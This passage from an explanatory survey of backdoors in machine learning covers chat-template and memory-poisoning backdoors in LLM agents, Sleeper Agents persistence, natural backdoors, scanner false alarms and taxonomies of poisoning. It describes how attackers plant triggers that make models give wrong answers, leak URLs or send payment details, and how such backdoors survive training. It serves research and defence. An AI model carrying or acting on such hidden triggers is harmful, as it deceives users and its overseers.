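- T′(m) = h followed by T(m), if the user's latest message contains the trigger.
- T′(m) = T(m), otherwise.

Without the trigger, the model receives exactly the same text as before, so the attack, like ImpNet, leaves ordinary answers unchanged.

The study tested 18 models from seven families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered 500 factual questions under four conditions, using either the original or the altered template, with or without the trigger phrase "please answer precisely". The hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers. Average accuracy fell from 89.6% to 14.8% when both the altered template and the trigger were present. Either one alone changed accuracy by less than two percentage points on average.

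A different instruction made the models include the attacker's web address in their answers. When the trigger was present, they did so about 90% of the time if told to show the address visibly and 67% of the time if told to encode it. They never did so without the trigger. The attack also worked with four programs for running models, because all of them use the template supplied in the file.

Results for agents varied more. On AgentDojo, a test of agents' resistance to malicious instructions, the altered template achieved the attacker's goal in 69% of triggered tasks with GPT-OSS-20B, 61% with Mistral-8B and 19% with Qwen3-8B. Without the trigger, the rate was at most 0.8%. In most of the failed attacks on Qwen, the model either concentrated on the user's task or ran out of space for its reasoning, so its lower rate does not seem to reflect deliberate resistance. On a second benchmark, GPT-OSS-20B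 carried out the attacker's action in 17.2% of tasks even with the original template and no trigger, and the attack raised this to 33.5%.

A user can find this backdoor by comparing the template with the original publisher's version, but many organisations customise templates for legitimate reasons, so a difference doesn't prove an attack. Hugging Face's automatic security scans didn't flag an altered file.

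A poisoned memory can persist between tasks in much the same way. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) describe AgentPoison as an attack that stores malicious examples in an agent's memory or document collection. A specially designed trigger makes the agent retrieve them, without further training. In Feng and colleagues' coding test, AgentPoison had an ASR of 98.0% on GPT-4o mini. Task accuracy was 56.7%, compared with 59.0% without the attack, so checking the agent's task performance would reveal almost nothing.

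Imu, Nahid and colleagues (2026), in *Cancerous Backdoor Attack*, combine altered weights with an altered program. The program counts how many different trigger words a user has mentioned and adds one of four hidden tokens to the model's input. The model has learned a different behaviour for each token:

1. Correct reasoning and a correct answer.
2. Reasoning with a missing step, but a correct answer.
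3. Wrong reasoning, but a correct answer.
4. Wrong reasoning and a wrong answer.

Imu and colleagues calculate a separate attack success rate for each stage because a single figure would hide the gradual decline. The attack requires both the altered weights and something that supplies the hidden tokens. The altered model behaves normally without those tokens, and they don't trigger the attack in an ordinary model. The attack therefore belongs in both categories of a scheme that classifies attacks by whether the attacker changed the model or the software around it.

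### Backdoor or prompt injection?

In a prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions into text that the model reads, such as a web page. An altered chat template also works by giving the model an instruction, which is a good reason to call it prompt injection. The model's weights contain no link between the trigger and the behaviour, and restoring the original template removes the problem completely. The chat-template study attributes the attack's success to the models' general tendency to obey instructions, and one of its tables compares the attack with other ways of injecting instructions.

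The argument for calling this attack a backdoor is that the attacker acts once, before the victim starts using the model. The altered file then stays dormant until a trigger arrives, often from an innocent user, and it still works after a restart. Ordinary prompt injection, by contrast, requires the attacker to get text into the model's input while the system is in use.

Defences also work differently against the two. AgentDojo's defence marks text from outside sources so that the model won't process it as instructions. It made no difference here because the template's instruction never passes through those sources. On the second benchmark, a defence that warns the model about injected instructions cut Mistral-8B's rate from 83% to 36%, but with that defence the agent completed none of its legitimate tasks, even without an attack.

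"Backdoor" seems the better name if it refers to the whole downloaded package, not just the weights. The same reasoning applies to AgentPoison, because the agent keeps the poisoned memories and a trigger determines when it uses them. However, putting an instruction on a web page for every visiting agent to send an email is prompt injection, because the attacker has changed nothing in the agent and the instruction needs no trigger.

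Feng and colleagues don't make this distinction in their formal definition. They count an attack as a backdoor if adding a trigger to a plan, memory or tool result changes the agent's behaviour from harmless to malicious. The web page meets this definition because its text reaches the agent as a tool result. An attack can also change from one kind to the other. If the agent saves the page's instruction in its memory and follows it only when a certain topic comes up later, the agent has a backdoor.

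The three schemes classify attacks like these quite differently. The last row of the table refers to a demonstration in the chat-template study. When a checkout form appeared, a shopping agent sent test payment details to the attacker, then completed the purchase as normal.

| Attack | Li, Liu and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadAgent with a trigger in a web page | During fine-tuning | Observation attack | Planning |
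| AgentPoison | Not covered | Not covered, as the attacker does no training | Memory |
| Altered template in a shopping agent | Not covered | Not covered, though the trigger is in an observation and the purchase is correct | No exact match, with planning closest |

### Does a backdoor survive later training?

A chat template is easy to replace, but a backdoor in the weights may survive several more rounds of training. The best-known early evidence is *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and others. Its models switched between normal and malicious behaviour depending on a condition such as the year stated in the prompt. The backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs meant to make it misbehave. According to the TrojAI report, adversarial training sometimes made the models better at recognising their triggers,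 which hid the behaviour instead of removing it.

Other methods have since removed the same kind of backdoor. Li, Liu and colleagues describe BEEAR, which looks for a change in the model's internal activity that produces harmful behaviour, then trains the model to behave safely despite that change. BEEAR reduced the ASR of *Sleeper Agents* backdoors to nearly zero. But for a later attack designed to be harder to detect in this way, it reduced the ASR only from 100% to 82%.

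Results also depend on the model. Li, Liu and colleagues planted a backdoor that made five models comply with harmful requests after a long quotation from Shakespeare, then trained them on 50 examples of refusals. The attack success rate (ASR) fell from 56% to 6% in Qwen3-4B-Instruct. In the other four models it rose by 2 to 8 percentage points, which is at most four of the 50 test prompts and could be chance. One of those four, the base version of Llama-3.2-3B, also began complying with all harmful requests without the quotation, up from 10%. The quotation no longer made any difference, so the high ASR did not show that the backdoor had survived.

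An attacker can also design a backdoor to last. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* presents a method called P-Trojan, which chooses the trigger so that ordinary training reinforces the backdoor. A gradient gives the direction in which training would change a set of values to reduce the model's error. If G_b is the gradient for the backdoor task and G_c the gradient for the clean task, P-Trojan looks for the trigger that maximises

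(G_b · G_c) / (‖G_b‖ ‖G_c‖).

This quantity is 1 when the gradients point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. It was 0.60 for P-Trojan's trigger and 0.20 for an ordinary rare-word trigger.

In the main experiment, the user fine-tuned the backdoored model on clean examples of the attacker's target task, which was judging whether film reviews are positive. The user then trained it on coding and mathematics, with some of the clean reviews mixed in. The results below are for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

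| Method | ASR at release | After clean reviews | After coding and mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets-style poisoning | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| BadEdit | 53% | 54% | 52% |
| P-Trojan | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The paper defines persistence as the final ASR divided by the ASR at release. BadEdit therefore has a persistence of 98%, although it works only about half the time. P-Trojan's persistence depended partly on the user's efforts to keep the model good at judging reviews. When the second round of training contained no reviews, its ASR fell to 67%. The backdoored model also scored 41% in mathematics after training, compared with 59% for a clean model, a difference that a user might notice.

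Huang and colleagues studied how to remove a backdoor when the defender doesn't know its trigger. They planted backdoors in Qwen3-8B that made it take actions such as deleting files or transferring money when it encountered a certain place name, language or network address. The defender then added a second backdoor with a known trigger and trained the model to behave normally when that trigger appeared. The researchers hoped that removing the known backdoor would also remove the unknown one.

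Simply adding the second backdoor erased the original in about 56% of 115 experiments. Among the others, Huang and colleagues count 15 cases in which the original survived fully, 10 in which it survived partly and 19 of rerouting, in which its trigger produced the second backdoor's action. Those 44 cases are 38% of the experiments, so the two percentages don't add up to 100%. The original never survived intact when both triggers were of the same type, such as two place names.

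Forty runs reached the final step, and in 35 of them the original backdoor's attack success rate (ASR) ended below 5%. When the attacker had planted two to four backdoors in the same model, adding another erased only 36% of them. But if the defender knew one of the attacker's triggers and trained against it directly, the ASR of the others also fell below 5% in 52 of 60 cases.

Rerouting is a problem for any classification that records only whether a backdoor survived, because the original trigger still works but the original behaviour has gone. Huang and colleagues also found that a model can recognise a trigger without acting on it. They trained some models to mention the second backdoor's trigger and then refuse the malicious action, and these models still recognised the trigger every time. In one model they examined internally, traces of the original trigger remained in the middle layers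 after the model's behaviour had returned to normal. A model with an ASR of zero no longer does what the attacker wanted, but its weights may still distinguish triggered inputs from ordinary ones.

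## When is a hidden weakness not a planted backdoor?

Every backdoor described so far began with an attacker changing something, such as training data, weights, a compiler or an agent's memory. But a model that nobody has tampered with can fail in much the same way when its input contains a certain pattern. A scanner that looks for triggers may not distinguish this kind of weakness from a planted backdoor.

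### Patches that work on untampered models

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker alters at the time of use to make an untampered model fail. The attacker usually calculates a separate alteration for each input, but a universal adversarial patch is a single pattern that works on most inputs, much like the corner mark in BadNets. Gao and colleagues call such a patch a "ghost" backdoor because the weakness exists even in a clean model.

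They distinguish a universal patch from a backdoor trigger in two ways. An attacker can choose any pattern as a trigger, whereas the pattern of a universal patch depends on the model. A trigger also usually has a much higher attack success rate (ASR), especially when the attacker wants the model to output a specific label.

The attacker can choose any trigger pattern in BadNets, but not in all backdoor attacks. According to *TABOR* (2019), the Trojaning Attack finds a natural weakness in a clean model, then strengthens it by retraining. Li and colleagues describe an attack that poisons training data with a universal adversarial pattern as the trigger. In the Targeted Bit Trojan and OneFlip, the attacker calculates the trigger from the model's weights.

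The evidence on success rates is mixed. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of the TrojAI programme, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) calculated patches for clean and backdoored traffic-sign classifiers. On clean models, no patch with the size and position of a planted trigger had an ASR above 80%, while the planted triggers almost always worked. However, the programme had trained these classifiers, to varying degrees, to resist adversarial examples, which may have weakened the patches. Some planted backdoors also have a low ASR, such as the 15% that Hughes and colleagues measured for labelling harmful prompts as safe.

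Li and colleagues write that a backdoor attacker has to interfere with training but already knows the trigger once the model is in use. They contrast this with an adversarial attacker, who does not interfere with training but has to query the model many times to find a change to the input that works, which can be too slow for a real-time attack.

The need for a search distinguishes BadNets from adversarial examples made for one input, but not from a universal patch, which the attacker can compute once and reuse. Control of training is a better criterion if it is broadened to include any change to the model, since bit flips and tampered compilers don't alter training. But this criterion depends on what the attacker did, and it may not be possible to determine that from the finished model.

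Goldwasser and colleagues instead point to secrecy, since only someone with the secret key can use their backdoor, while anyone can potentially exploit natural adversarial examples. The backdoor also needs much smaller changes to the input. For an input of d numbers, the change is about d^ε in size, where ε is small, compared with about √d for natural adversarial examples. These differences apply to their cryptographic backdoors but not to BadNets, whose mark works for anyone who discovers it.

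### Shortcut features

Some natural weaknesses come from shortcut features, cues that predict the label in the training data but aren't what the task is about. If most training photographs of cows show grass, a network may use the grass to recognise cows. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that identifies facilities in aerial photographs. Schools often have a football pitch and military bases rarely do, so the model may mistake a base with a pitch for a school. An adversary who knew this could build a pitch to disguise a base.

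Reese and colleagues call this a "natural vulnerability" because "trojan" implies that somebody meant to manipulate the model. To measure it, they compare how often a model misclassifies one class of image when an incidental attribute, such as the time of day, has one value or another. Suppose the error rates are p and p′ in samples of n and n′ images, and p* is the error rate for both samples together. The score is

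(p − p′) / √(p*(1 − p*)(1/n + 1/n′)),

and a score far from zero means that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. For one model trained on satellite images, the score for military facilities and the hour of day was −14.3.

That doesn't prove the hour caused the errors. The method assumes that attributes such as the hour and the location are independent, which is doubtful for satellite images. Reese and colleagues also tried many ways of dividing the day and kept the one with the most extreme score.

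### Natural backdoors in downloaded models

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, searched for natural backdoors in 56 models that their developers had trained in the ordinary way. Forty of the models classified images, 14 processed text and two analysed computer code. Tao and colleagues count a weakness as a backdoor if it meets three conditions, whatever its origin:

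- The model is accurate on ordinary inputs.
- One fixed transformation makes it give a chosen wrong label to most inputs, or to most inputs from one class.
- A person would still classify the transformed input correctly.

They looked for a natural counterpart to each of 20 published backdoor attacks. For image models, the search adjusted a transformation to produce the target label as often as possible, with a penalty that rose steeply as the transformation neared a size limit. The natural trigger could be no larger than its planted counterpart.

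Every model tested had at least one natural backdoor, for a total of 315. Existing scanners found at most 65, all of them patches. In one ImageNet model, a patch covering 0.9% of the image had an attack success rate of 93.82%, while the planted trigger used for comparison covered 4.6%. In a model that classifies film reviews, adding the word "tomatoes" could change the output for 90% of test reviews.

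The results varied widely by type of trigger. The table shows average ASR across 20 CIFAR-10 models, using the best result for each model.

| Natural counterpart of | Average ASR |
|---|---|
| Composite trigger, which mixes in half of another image | 99.95% |
| Invisible pattern across the whole image | 95.53% |
| Patch | 88.31% |
| Input-aware trigger, different for each image | 57.73% |
| WaNet, a slight warping of the image | 31.50% |

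The highest figure is the least impressive because, as Tao and colleagues acknowledge, a label is very likely to change when half of the picture comes from another class. A person might not be able to choose a single correct label for such a picture either, so this type hardly meets the third condition.

The weaknesses seem to come mainly from the training data. Tao and colleagues designed triggers using three CIFAR-10 models and tested them on models with different architectures. Most had an attack success rate above 70%, compared with the 10% expected from random guessing, so the models had probably learned similar misleading features from the same images.

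In *Universal Soldier*, Xu, Ersoy and colleagues (2023) found that universal perturbations, which are small changes that work on many inputs, needed to alter images less to mislead backdoored models than clean ones. This difference might still help a scanner, and they used it to detect backdoors in a test with 240 models. Tao and colleagues compared the tiny natural patch in the ImageNet model with a trigger as its attacker had designed it. A backdoored model may also respond to a much smaller pattern than that trigger, so the two results need not conflict.

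### Everyday objects with new labels

*Natural Backdoor Datasets* by Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) uses the term "natural backdoor" in another sense. They wanted to study physical triggers without taking thousands of photographs, so they looked for suitable objects in the existing image collections ImageNet and Open Images. For example, if many pictures of tables include a pencil, a researcher can relabel those pictures "chair" and train a model in which the pencil is a trigger.

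To find such objects, they built a network linking objects that appear in the same images. A good trigger appears often and alongside many other objects. Those other objects should rarely appear together, or the model may link them to the target label too. In Open Images, this method identified jeans, wheels and chairs as triggers.

The objects did not act as triggers on their own. Without relabelling, models gave the target label to 0% of images containing the trigger object. When relabelled images made up 20% of the training data, the rate was 68%, and clean accuracy fell from 79% to 72%. These are planted backdoors with natural triggers, even though the attacker doesn't alter any pixels.

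They were also hard to detect. Neural Cleanse identified the correct target label in only 16% of the models. A method called Spectral Signatures found 65% of the poisoned images, but removing the images it flagged and retraining lowered the trigger's success by only 4% on average.

### False alarms

Natural backdoors can mislead scanners meant to find planted ones. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) report in *EX-RAY* that up to 40% of the 552 clean models in the second round of the TrojAI competition had natural backdoors that were hard to distinguish from planted ones. In one clean model, two classes of sign were both blue octagons and differed only in a small symbol at the centre. A scanner reported a backdoor because adding something like the second sign's symbol to the first sign changed the model's answer.

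Reese and colleagues give much lower figures. They counted the clean models that at least half of the competing teams' best detectors got wrong, which came to 1% to 14% in each of the first 12 rounds. The count for the second round was two out of 72. They used a different set of models from that round, and a model that one scanner misclassifies may not be misclassified by most.

EX-RAY tries to reduce these false alarms. It starts with a trigger that a scanner has found, which makes the model classify images from class V as class T. It then makes two comparisons:

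1. It finds the smallest set of neurons whose values, when swapped between images of V and T, also swap the model's answers.
2. It finds the corresponding set for images of V with and without the trigger.

If the two sets overlap heavily, the trigger consists of features that normally distinguish the classes, and EX-RAY treats it as natural. For example, a small patch resembling a junco's eyes and beak made an untampered model classify 78% of hummingbird pictures as juncos.

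EX-RAY removed between 78% and 100% of one scanner's false alarms, but increased the number of planted backdoors missed by up to 30%. An attacker could try to exploit EX-RAY's rule by choosing a trigger that looks like part of the target class. For example, if somebody planted a beak in the training data as a trigger for the class "bird", the network might use the same neurons for it as for the beaks of ordinary birds.

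### When a trigger is just another feature

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that this difficulty is unavoidable. Many defences treat poisoned examples as outliers in the training data, but a defender can't recognise an outlier without knowing what normal data look like, and nobody has an adequate formal description of natural images.

They planted a backdoor by pasting hats onto some of ImageNet's cat pictures without changing the labels. The trained model then tended to classify other things wearing hats as cats. Even when a model is trained on unaltered ImageNet data, adding a tennis ball to a picture can make the model classify it as a tennis ball. Adding antlers similarly pushes CIFAR-10 models towards "deer".

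These examples are not a formal proof, but a simple case supports the conclusion. Suppose one collection of photographs contains many cats in hats because its owner likes them, and an attacker deliberately assembles an identical collection. An algorithm that receives only the images and labels must treat both collections the same way.

Every defence therefore depends on some assumption that an attacker can try to break. Some defences assume that the trigger is small, some that the network represents poisoned examples differently from clean ones, and some that poisoned examples don't help the model classify clean data.

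Khaddaj and colleagues assume instead that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. A feature here is any yes-or-no property of an input, such as whether it contains a hat. Let g(k) measure how confidently a model gives examples with that feature their assigned labels when exactly k of its training examples have it. The feature's strength is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

the improvement from adding one more such example. Before the attack, the model should not link the trigger to the attacker's label, so g(0) is low. If p poisoned examples make the attack succeed, g(p) is high, and g must rise steeply somewhere in between. A natural feature that was stronger than the trigger would itself make a better trigger, so they see no reason for a defence to pick out the weaker one.

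To find the strongest feature without knowing what it is, they trained 100,000 networks for each experiment, usually on random halves of a poisoned CIFAR-10 training set. They used the results to estimate how much each training example affects the answer for every other example. Poisoned examples should strongly support one another, so the method searches for groups that do. It scores each example by how often it appears in such a group, removes the highest-scoring 10%, and trains a new network on the rest.

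The table shows accuracy on images with the trigger for five of the eight attacks tested. Higher figures mean a better defence. Inverse Self-Paced Learning (ISPL), an earlier method, assumes that poisoned examples don't improve accuracy on clean ones.

| Attack | Poisoning rate | No defence | ISPL | Khaddaj and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False labels | 1.5% | 19.9% | 86.2% | 85.1% |
| False labels | 5% | 12.9% | 85.8% | 83.1% |
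| Clean-label, images made harder to recognise | 5% | 41.9% | 86.1% | 84.8% |
| Clean-label, trigger only | 5% | 71.7% | 82.3% | 84.0% |
| Clean-label, trigger only | 10% | 52.1% | 71.3% | 84.7% |

ISPL did slightly better in six of the eight tests. The new method was more consistent, since its accuracy with the trigger never fell below 83%. It lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

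The assumption about strength failed at first for the second attack in the table. Even half of the dataset contained so many poisoned examples that adding another made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. Training on random 30% samples fixed this, but Khaddaj and colleagues could spot the problem because they knew which examples they had poisoned, and an ordinary defender could not have spotted it without that knowledge.

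A more basic problem is that even a clean dataset has a strongest feature. Khaddaj and colleagues note that adding a picture of a rare dog breed quickly improves accuracy on that breed. Their method might remove such pictures, and it always removes a fixed share of the data. It can limit a strong feature's influence, but it can't show that an attacker planted the feature.

### An attack that installs nothing

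In *Everyone's a little bit racist*, Cerreta and Costa describe what they call a backdoor attack that needs no installation. The attacker can only send images to a finished classifier and read its outputs. A search program tries masks that alter parts of each image, such as by lightening or darkening them, and keeps those that make the outputs useful for a different task. The attacker then uses the best mask in a "wrapper" that alters each input and reinterprets each output.

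The first attack was on a network that reads handwritten digits. With the right mask over images of handwritten letters, the network answered 4 for A and 8 for B, and it was correct for 96.45% of 2,000 letters.

The second target was FalconsAI, a commercial-grade classifier that flags images as unsafe for work. Cerreta and Costa used its "normal" and "unsafe" answers to sort photographs of faces into two groups, a task where random guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was 73% to 86% for separating black faces from white faces, but only 64% to 66% for sorting by gender or by whether the person was over 25. Each mask took about five hours to find and could require up to 26 million queries, so a provider could make the attack much harder by limiting queries.

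The result resembles Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's face counter, which also performed a second task. But their attacker trained the network to perform that task, while Cerreta and Costa's attacker uses correlations that the classifier had already learned. The attack doesn't affect the provider's other customers, because the mask and the new meanings of the answers exist only in the attacker's wrapper.

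Adversarial reprogramming, in which an attacker finds an alteration that makes an unmodified model perform a new task, is a closer match. Cerreta and Costa distinguish their method from it because theirs uses simpler alterations, focuses on existing biases and works without access to the model's internals, but none of these differences makes it a backdoor. Their method also relies on a long search through queries, which Li and colleagues describe as characteristic of adversarial attacks. "Black-box reprogramming" would describe it better than "backdoor".

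### A property or a history?

The cases in this section differ in whether an attacker changed the model or its training, and in whether one fixed pattern causes the failure.

| Case | Did an attacker change the model or its training? | Does one fixed pattern cause the failure? |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets corner mark | Yes | Yes |
| Relabelled everyday objects | Yes | Yes, any example of the object |
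| Goldwasser and colleagues' key | Yes | No, the alteration can differ for each input |
| Universal adversarial patch | No | Yes |
| Tao and colleagues' natural patches | No | Yes |
| Cerreta and Costa's masks | No | One mask, but the attacker also reinterprets the answers |

The term "backdoor" is most useful when it means that a model responds to a trigger because of a change an attacker made. If the tampering produces no such response, the attack has failed. A model that responds similarly without any tampering has a natural backdoor, which can be just as dangerous to the people who rely on the model.

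A scanner that receives only the finished model can test for a hidden weakness but not for whether somebody planted it. If the scanners in the TrojAI competition had flagged all the natural backdoors that Liu and colleagues describe, they would have produced about 220 false alarms under the competition's rules, which label models by whether somebody poisoned them. Under Tao and colleagues' definition, those results would be correct. Published error rates for scanners therefore depend on which definition the test uses.

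A test for whether a model has a hidden trigger must limit how large the trigger may be and how often it must work, since a large enough patch will change almost any model's answer. Showing that someone planted the weakness takes other evidence, such as a trusted copy of the weights or records of where the data came from. Even a complete check that the trainer followed the correct procedure may not be enough, because the attacker described by Goldwasser and colleagues can hide a backdoor by manipulating the random numbers used in training.

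Whether a backdoor was planted also affects what the model's owner should do next. Liu and colleagues recommend rejecting a model with a planted backdoor, but think users can often accept a natural one between similar classes if they know about it. Switching suppliers may not remove a natural backdoor, because another model trained on the same data may have it too. Tao and colleagues tried retraining a model on the triggers they had found. On one model, this cut the attack success rate of natural patches from 95% to 27% and lowered clean accuracy by two percentage points, but composite triggers still worked every time.

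## Is a backdoor a kind of data poisoning?

Data poisoning is a method of attack, and a backdoor is one possible result. Attackers often plant backdoors by poisoning training data, but they can also plant them without altering any data. Some papers still treat the two terms as nearly the same. Taxonomies of poisoning handle the overlap differently, partly because some define poisoning by what the attacker changes and others by the damage the attack does.

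### Two overlapping sets

Poisoning is older than backdoors in neural networks. Vassilev and colleagues date the first known poisoning attack to 2006, eleven years before BadNets. The 2006 attack targeted a system that generated signatures for recognising computer worms.

*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2008 attack on a spam filter by Nelson and others. The attacker fills spam emails with words from ordinary mail. Once the filter has trained on these emails, it treats those words as signs of spam and blocks legitimate messages. The attack has no trigger and only makes the filter less accurate.

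Feature collision, another attack without a trigger, makes a model misclassify one particular image. Let f(x) be the features that a pretrained network extracts from an image x. The attacker starts with an ordinary training image x_b, such as a picture of a dog, and wants the model to give its label to a different image, x_t. They look for the poisoned image x that minimises

‖f(x) − f(x_t)‖² + β‖x − x_b‖².

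The first term makes the network represent x much as it represents x_t. The second keeps x looking like the dog, so that the label "dog" still seems correct, and β sets the balance between the two terms. If the victim then trains a new last layer on such images, the model is likely to classify x_t as a dog too, without the attacker having to alter x_t.

Data poisoning and backdoors therefore form two overlapping sets. The middle column below is the overlap.

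| Data poisoning without a backdoor | Data poisoning that plants a backdoor | Backdoor without data poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary words added to spam | BadNets corner mark | Handcrafted weights |
| Feature collision | Glasses that fool face recognition | ImpNet's altered compiler |
| Fake ratings that promote a product | Gibberish after a trigger phrase | Bits flipped in memory |

Malicious data ordering is on the edge of the overlap, because the attacker controls the order of the training data but not its contents.

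The real incidents that Vassilev and colleagues list belong in the first column. In 2016, users taught Microsoft's Tay chatbot to make offensive statements in less than a day. At about the same time, spammers sent millions of emails to try to weaken Gmail's filter. Someone also submitted altered samples of a ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that identifies malicious files, and the service then misclassified that family. All three attacks relied on the model continuing to learn after its release, and none needed a trigger.

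Poisoning that damages the whole model is also easier to detect than a backdoor. According to Vassilev and colleagues, developers can usually spot such poisoning by monitoring the model's accuracy.

### Where the surveys draw the line

Gao and colleagues reserve "data poisoning" for attacks that lower a model's overall accuracy. Their definition excludes feature collision and the corner-mark backdoor, even when a contributor plants the backdoor by supplying stamped images. They use "poisoning" more loosely when they name one of their six attack surfaces "code poisoning", which can leave accuracy unchanged.

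Li and colleagues separate classical poisoning, which lowers overall accuracy, from advanced poisoning, which causes errors only on inputs the attacker selects. They treat backdoors as distinct from both. But they call the largest group of backdoor attacks "poisoning-based", so in their survey "poisoning" can mean either a different kind of attack or a way to plant a backdoor.

Goldblum and colleagues classify attacks by whether the attacker needs access to the model's inputs after deployment. They call attacks that don't need this access "training-only" and equate those that do, attacks on "both training and testing", with backdoors. This rule fails when innocent users supply the trigger, because the attacker then doesn't need access to the inputs. For example, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's film-review backdoor responds to any mention of Ed Wood.

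Subpopulation poisoning has a similar problem. The attacker mislabels training examples that share certain features, and the model then misclassifies other inputs with those features. Vassilev and colleagues count this as targeted poisoning, but the shared features work just like a semantic trigger, and it is hard to see a principled difference between this and the Ed Wood attack.

Cinà and colleagues classify backdoor poisoning as one of three types of data poisoning, alongside indiscriminate poisoning, which aims to cause as many errors as possible on clean inputs, and targeted poisoning, which aims to cause errors on a specific set of clean inputs. Their definition of data poisoning includes attackers who gain some control over training, such as a hired trainer. Under this definition, the original BadNets attacker is a data poisoner, even though the customer supplied the training data.

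"Targeted" can mean two things. An attack is sample-specific if the attacker chooses which inputs the model gets wrong, and error-specific if the attacker chooses which wrong answer it gives. Surveys of poisoning usually use "targeted" to mean sample-specific, whereas papers on backdoors usually use it to mean error-specific.

*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, a later survey by Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), uses the same three types but defines data poisoning more narrowly. It puts tampering with a model's weights or structure in a separate category, "model attacks". Backdoors therefore appear in both categories, with the corner mark under data poisoning and handcrafted weights under model attacks. The survey also sorts poisoning by whether the attacker alters labels, inputs or both. Most backdoor attacks alter both, but one called FLIP alters only labels.

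### How NIST organises its taxonomy

The executive summary of Vassilev and colleagues' 2025 taxonomy for NIST lists the five axes below, which are applied here to a contributor who plants the corner mark.

| Axis | Classification of the attack |
|---|---|
| Type of AI system | Predictive |
| Stage of the life cycle | Training |
| Attacker's goal | Violate integrity |
| Attacker's capabilities | Control some training data and later inputs |
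| Attacker's knowledge | Depends on what the contributor knows |

The chapter on predictive AI and the slides by Vassilev (2025), *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, both list only four axes. The type of system instead determines which of two attack trees applies, one for predictive and one for generative AI. Each tree branches mainly by the attacker's goal, and diagrams link the attacks to the capabilities they require.

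For predictive AI, Vassilev and colleagues list six attacker capabilities. Four are control of the training data, the model, the test inputs and the source code. Another is the ability to query the model. The last, "label limit", is actually a restriction, because the attacker can't set labels, as in a clean-label attack. For generative AI, they list four capabilities, dropping label limit and control of source code and test inputs, and adding control of outside resources, such as web pages the model will read.

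In Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy, a backdoor is a kind of poisoning but not always a kind of data poisoning. They define poisoning as an attack during training, so it can involve data, labels, code or the model itself. Their section on backdoor poisoning includes architectural backdoors, which need no poisoned data.

The glossary is less precise, because it confuses the backdoor with its trigger. It defines a "trojan" as a malicious change to a model, but treats the word as interchangeable with "backdoor pattern", which it defines as a change to an input.

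### One name, three identifiers

The 2025 edition introduced an index that gives each attack an identifier. Vassilev explains that the identifiers allow precise references and should help companies build products that check compliance. The table shows the entries for poisoning, without the "NISTAML" prefix that every identifier has.

| Attack | Predictive AI | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Availability (.013) | Availability and integrity (.013) |
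| Clean-label poisoning | Availability and integrity (.012) | Not listed |
| Targeted poisoning | Integrity (.024) | Integrity (.024) |
| Backdoor poisoning | Integrity (.023) | Integrity and privacy (.023) |
| Clean-label backdoor | Integrity (.021) | Not listed |
| Model poisoning | Availability (.011), integrity (.026), supply chain (.051) | Supply chain (.051) |

The numbering is inconsistent. Clean-label poisoning has the same identifier under two goals, while model poisoning has a different identifier in each of three places. Supply chain is also an odd heading beside availability, integrity and privacy, because it describes how an attack reaches the victim rather than what it damages.

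Anyone using the index to find backdoors in predictive models would need to search for at least four identifiers: .021, .023, .026 and .051. The last two also cover attacks without a trigger.

The generative chapter doesn't quite match its index either. It discusses both data poisoning and model poisoning under supply-chain attacks, but the index lists only model poisoning there. One of the chapter's examples of targeted poisoning, a trigger phrase that makes a model produce useless text, also meets the glossary's definition of a backdoor.

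Some of this may change. In June 2025, NIST posted a notice on the web page for Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy that there is an error on page x, where the index begins, which it plans to correct in a later update. An earlier correction, in April, changed only authors' affiliations and descriptions of the figures.

NIST (2025) planned to update the taxonomy every year. Vassilev and colleagues published a new draft on 9 November 2026 under a different number, SP 2400-102, which is open for comments until 18 December. Its abstract describes the same hierarchy of methods, stages, goals, capabilities and knowledge. According to NIST (2026), the draft focuses on agents and adds a separate index of attacks on them. It also replaces "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence". Until NIST finalises the draft, the 2025 edition is safer to cite, preferably with the edition stated beside any identifier.

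### What does "model poisoning" mean?

In federated learning, model poisoning means that a participant sends the server a malicious update. It differs from data poisoning, in which a participant trains normally on poisoned images and doesn't alter the resulting weights. If the server averages 100 updates, for example, an attacker who alters the weights can multiply their own update by 100 to cancel out the averaging.

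Vassilev and colleagues report that lowering the shared model's accuracy this way usually requires a large share of the participants to be malicious. Most backdoors planted this way fade if the malicious participants no longer take part regularly. The backdoors last longer in the weights that the model uses least.

In writing about supply chains, model poisoning means supplying a harmful model or component. The supplier may control the entire model, and the user may never see how it was trained. One example is Dropout Attack, which manipulates dropout, a technique that switches off random neurons during training. By controlling which neurons are switched off, the attacker makes the model less accurate on chosen classes. The attack alters no data and has no trigger, so it is model poisoning without data poisoning or a backdoor.

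The two meanings cover attacks that need different defences. A federated server can compare updates from many participants and exclude suspicious ones, although attackers can design updates to avoid detection. Someone who downloads a finished model has no updates to compare, but can check where the model came from, inspect it for backdoors, and limit the damage its outputs could do.

Supply-chain model poisoning can also refer to malicious code in a model. Vassilev warns separately that some file formats can run code as soon as a user loads the model. Such code could take over the computer without changing the model's answers, in which case the model itself has no backdoor.

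Vassilev and colleagues use "model poisoning" in a third sense, which doesn't depend on shared training or suppliers. They apply it to the Trojaning Attack because the attack modifies a trained network, although the attacker does this by retraining the network on examples with a trigger. They also treat access to a public fine-tuning service as control of the model. By that reasoning, the customers who taught GPT-4 a cipher had model control, even though they could only upload data.

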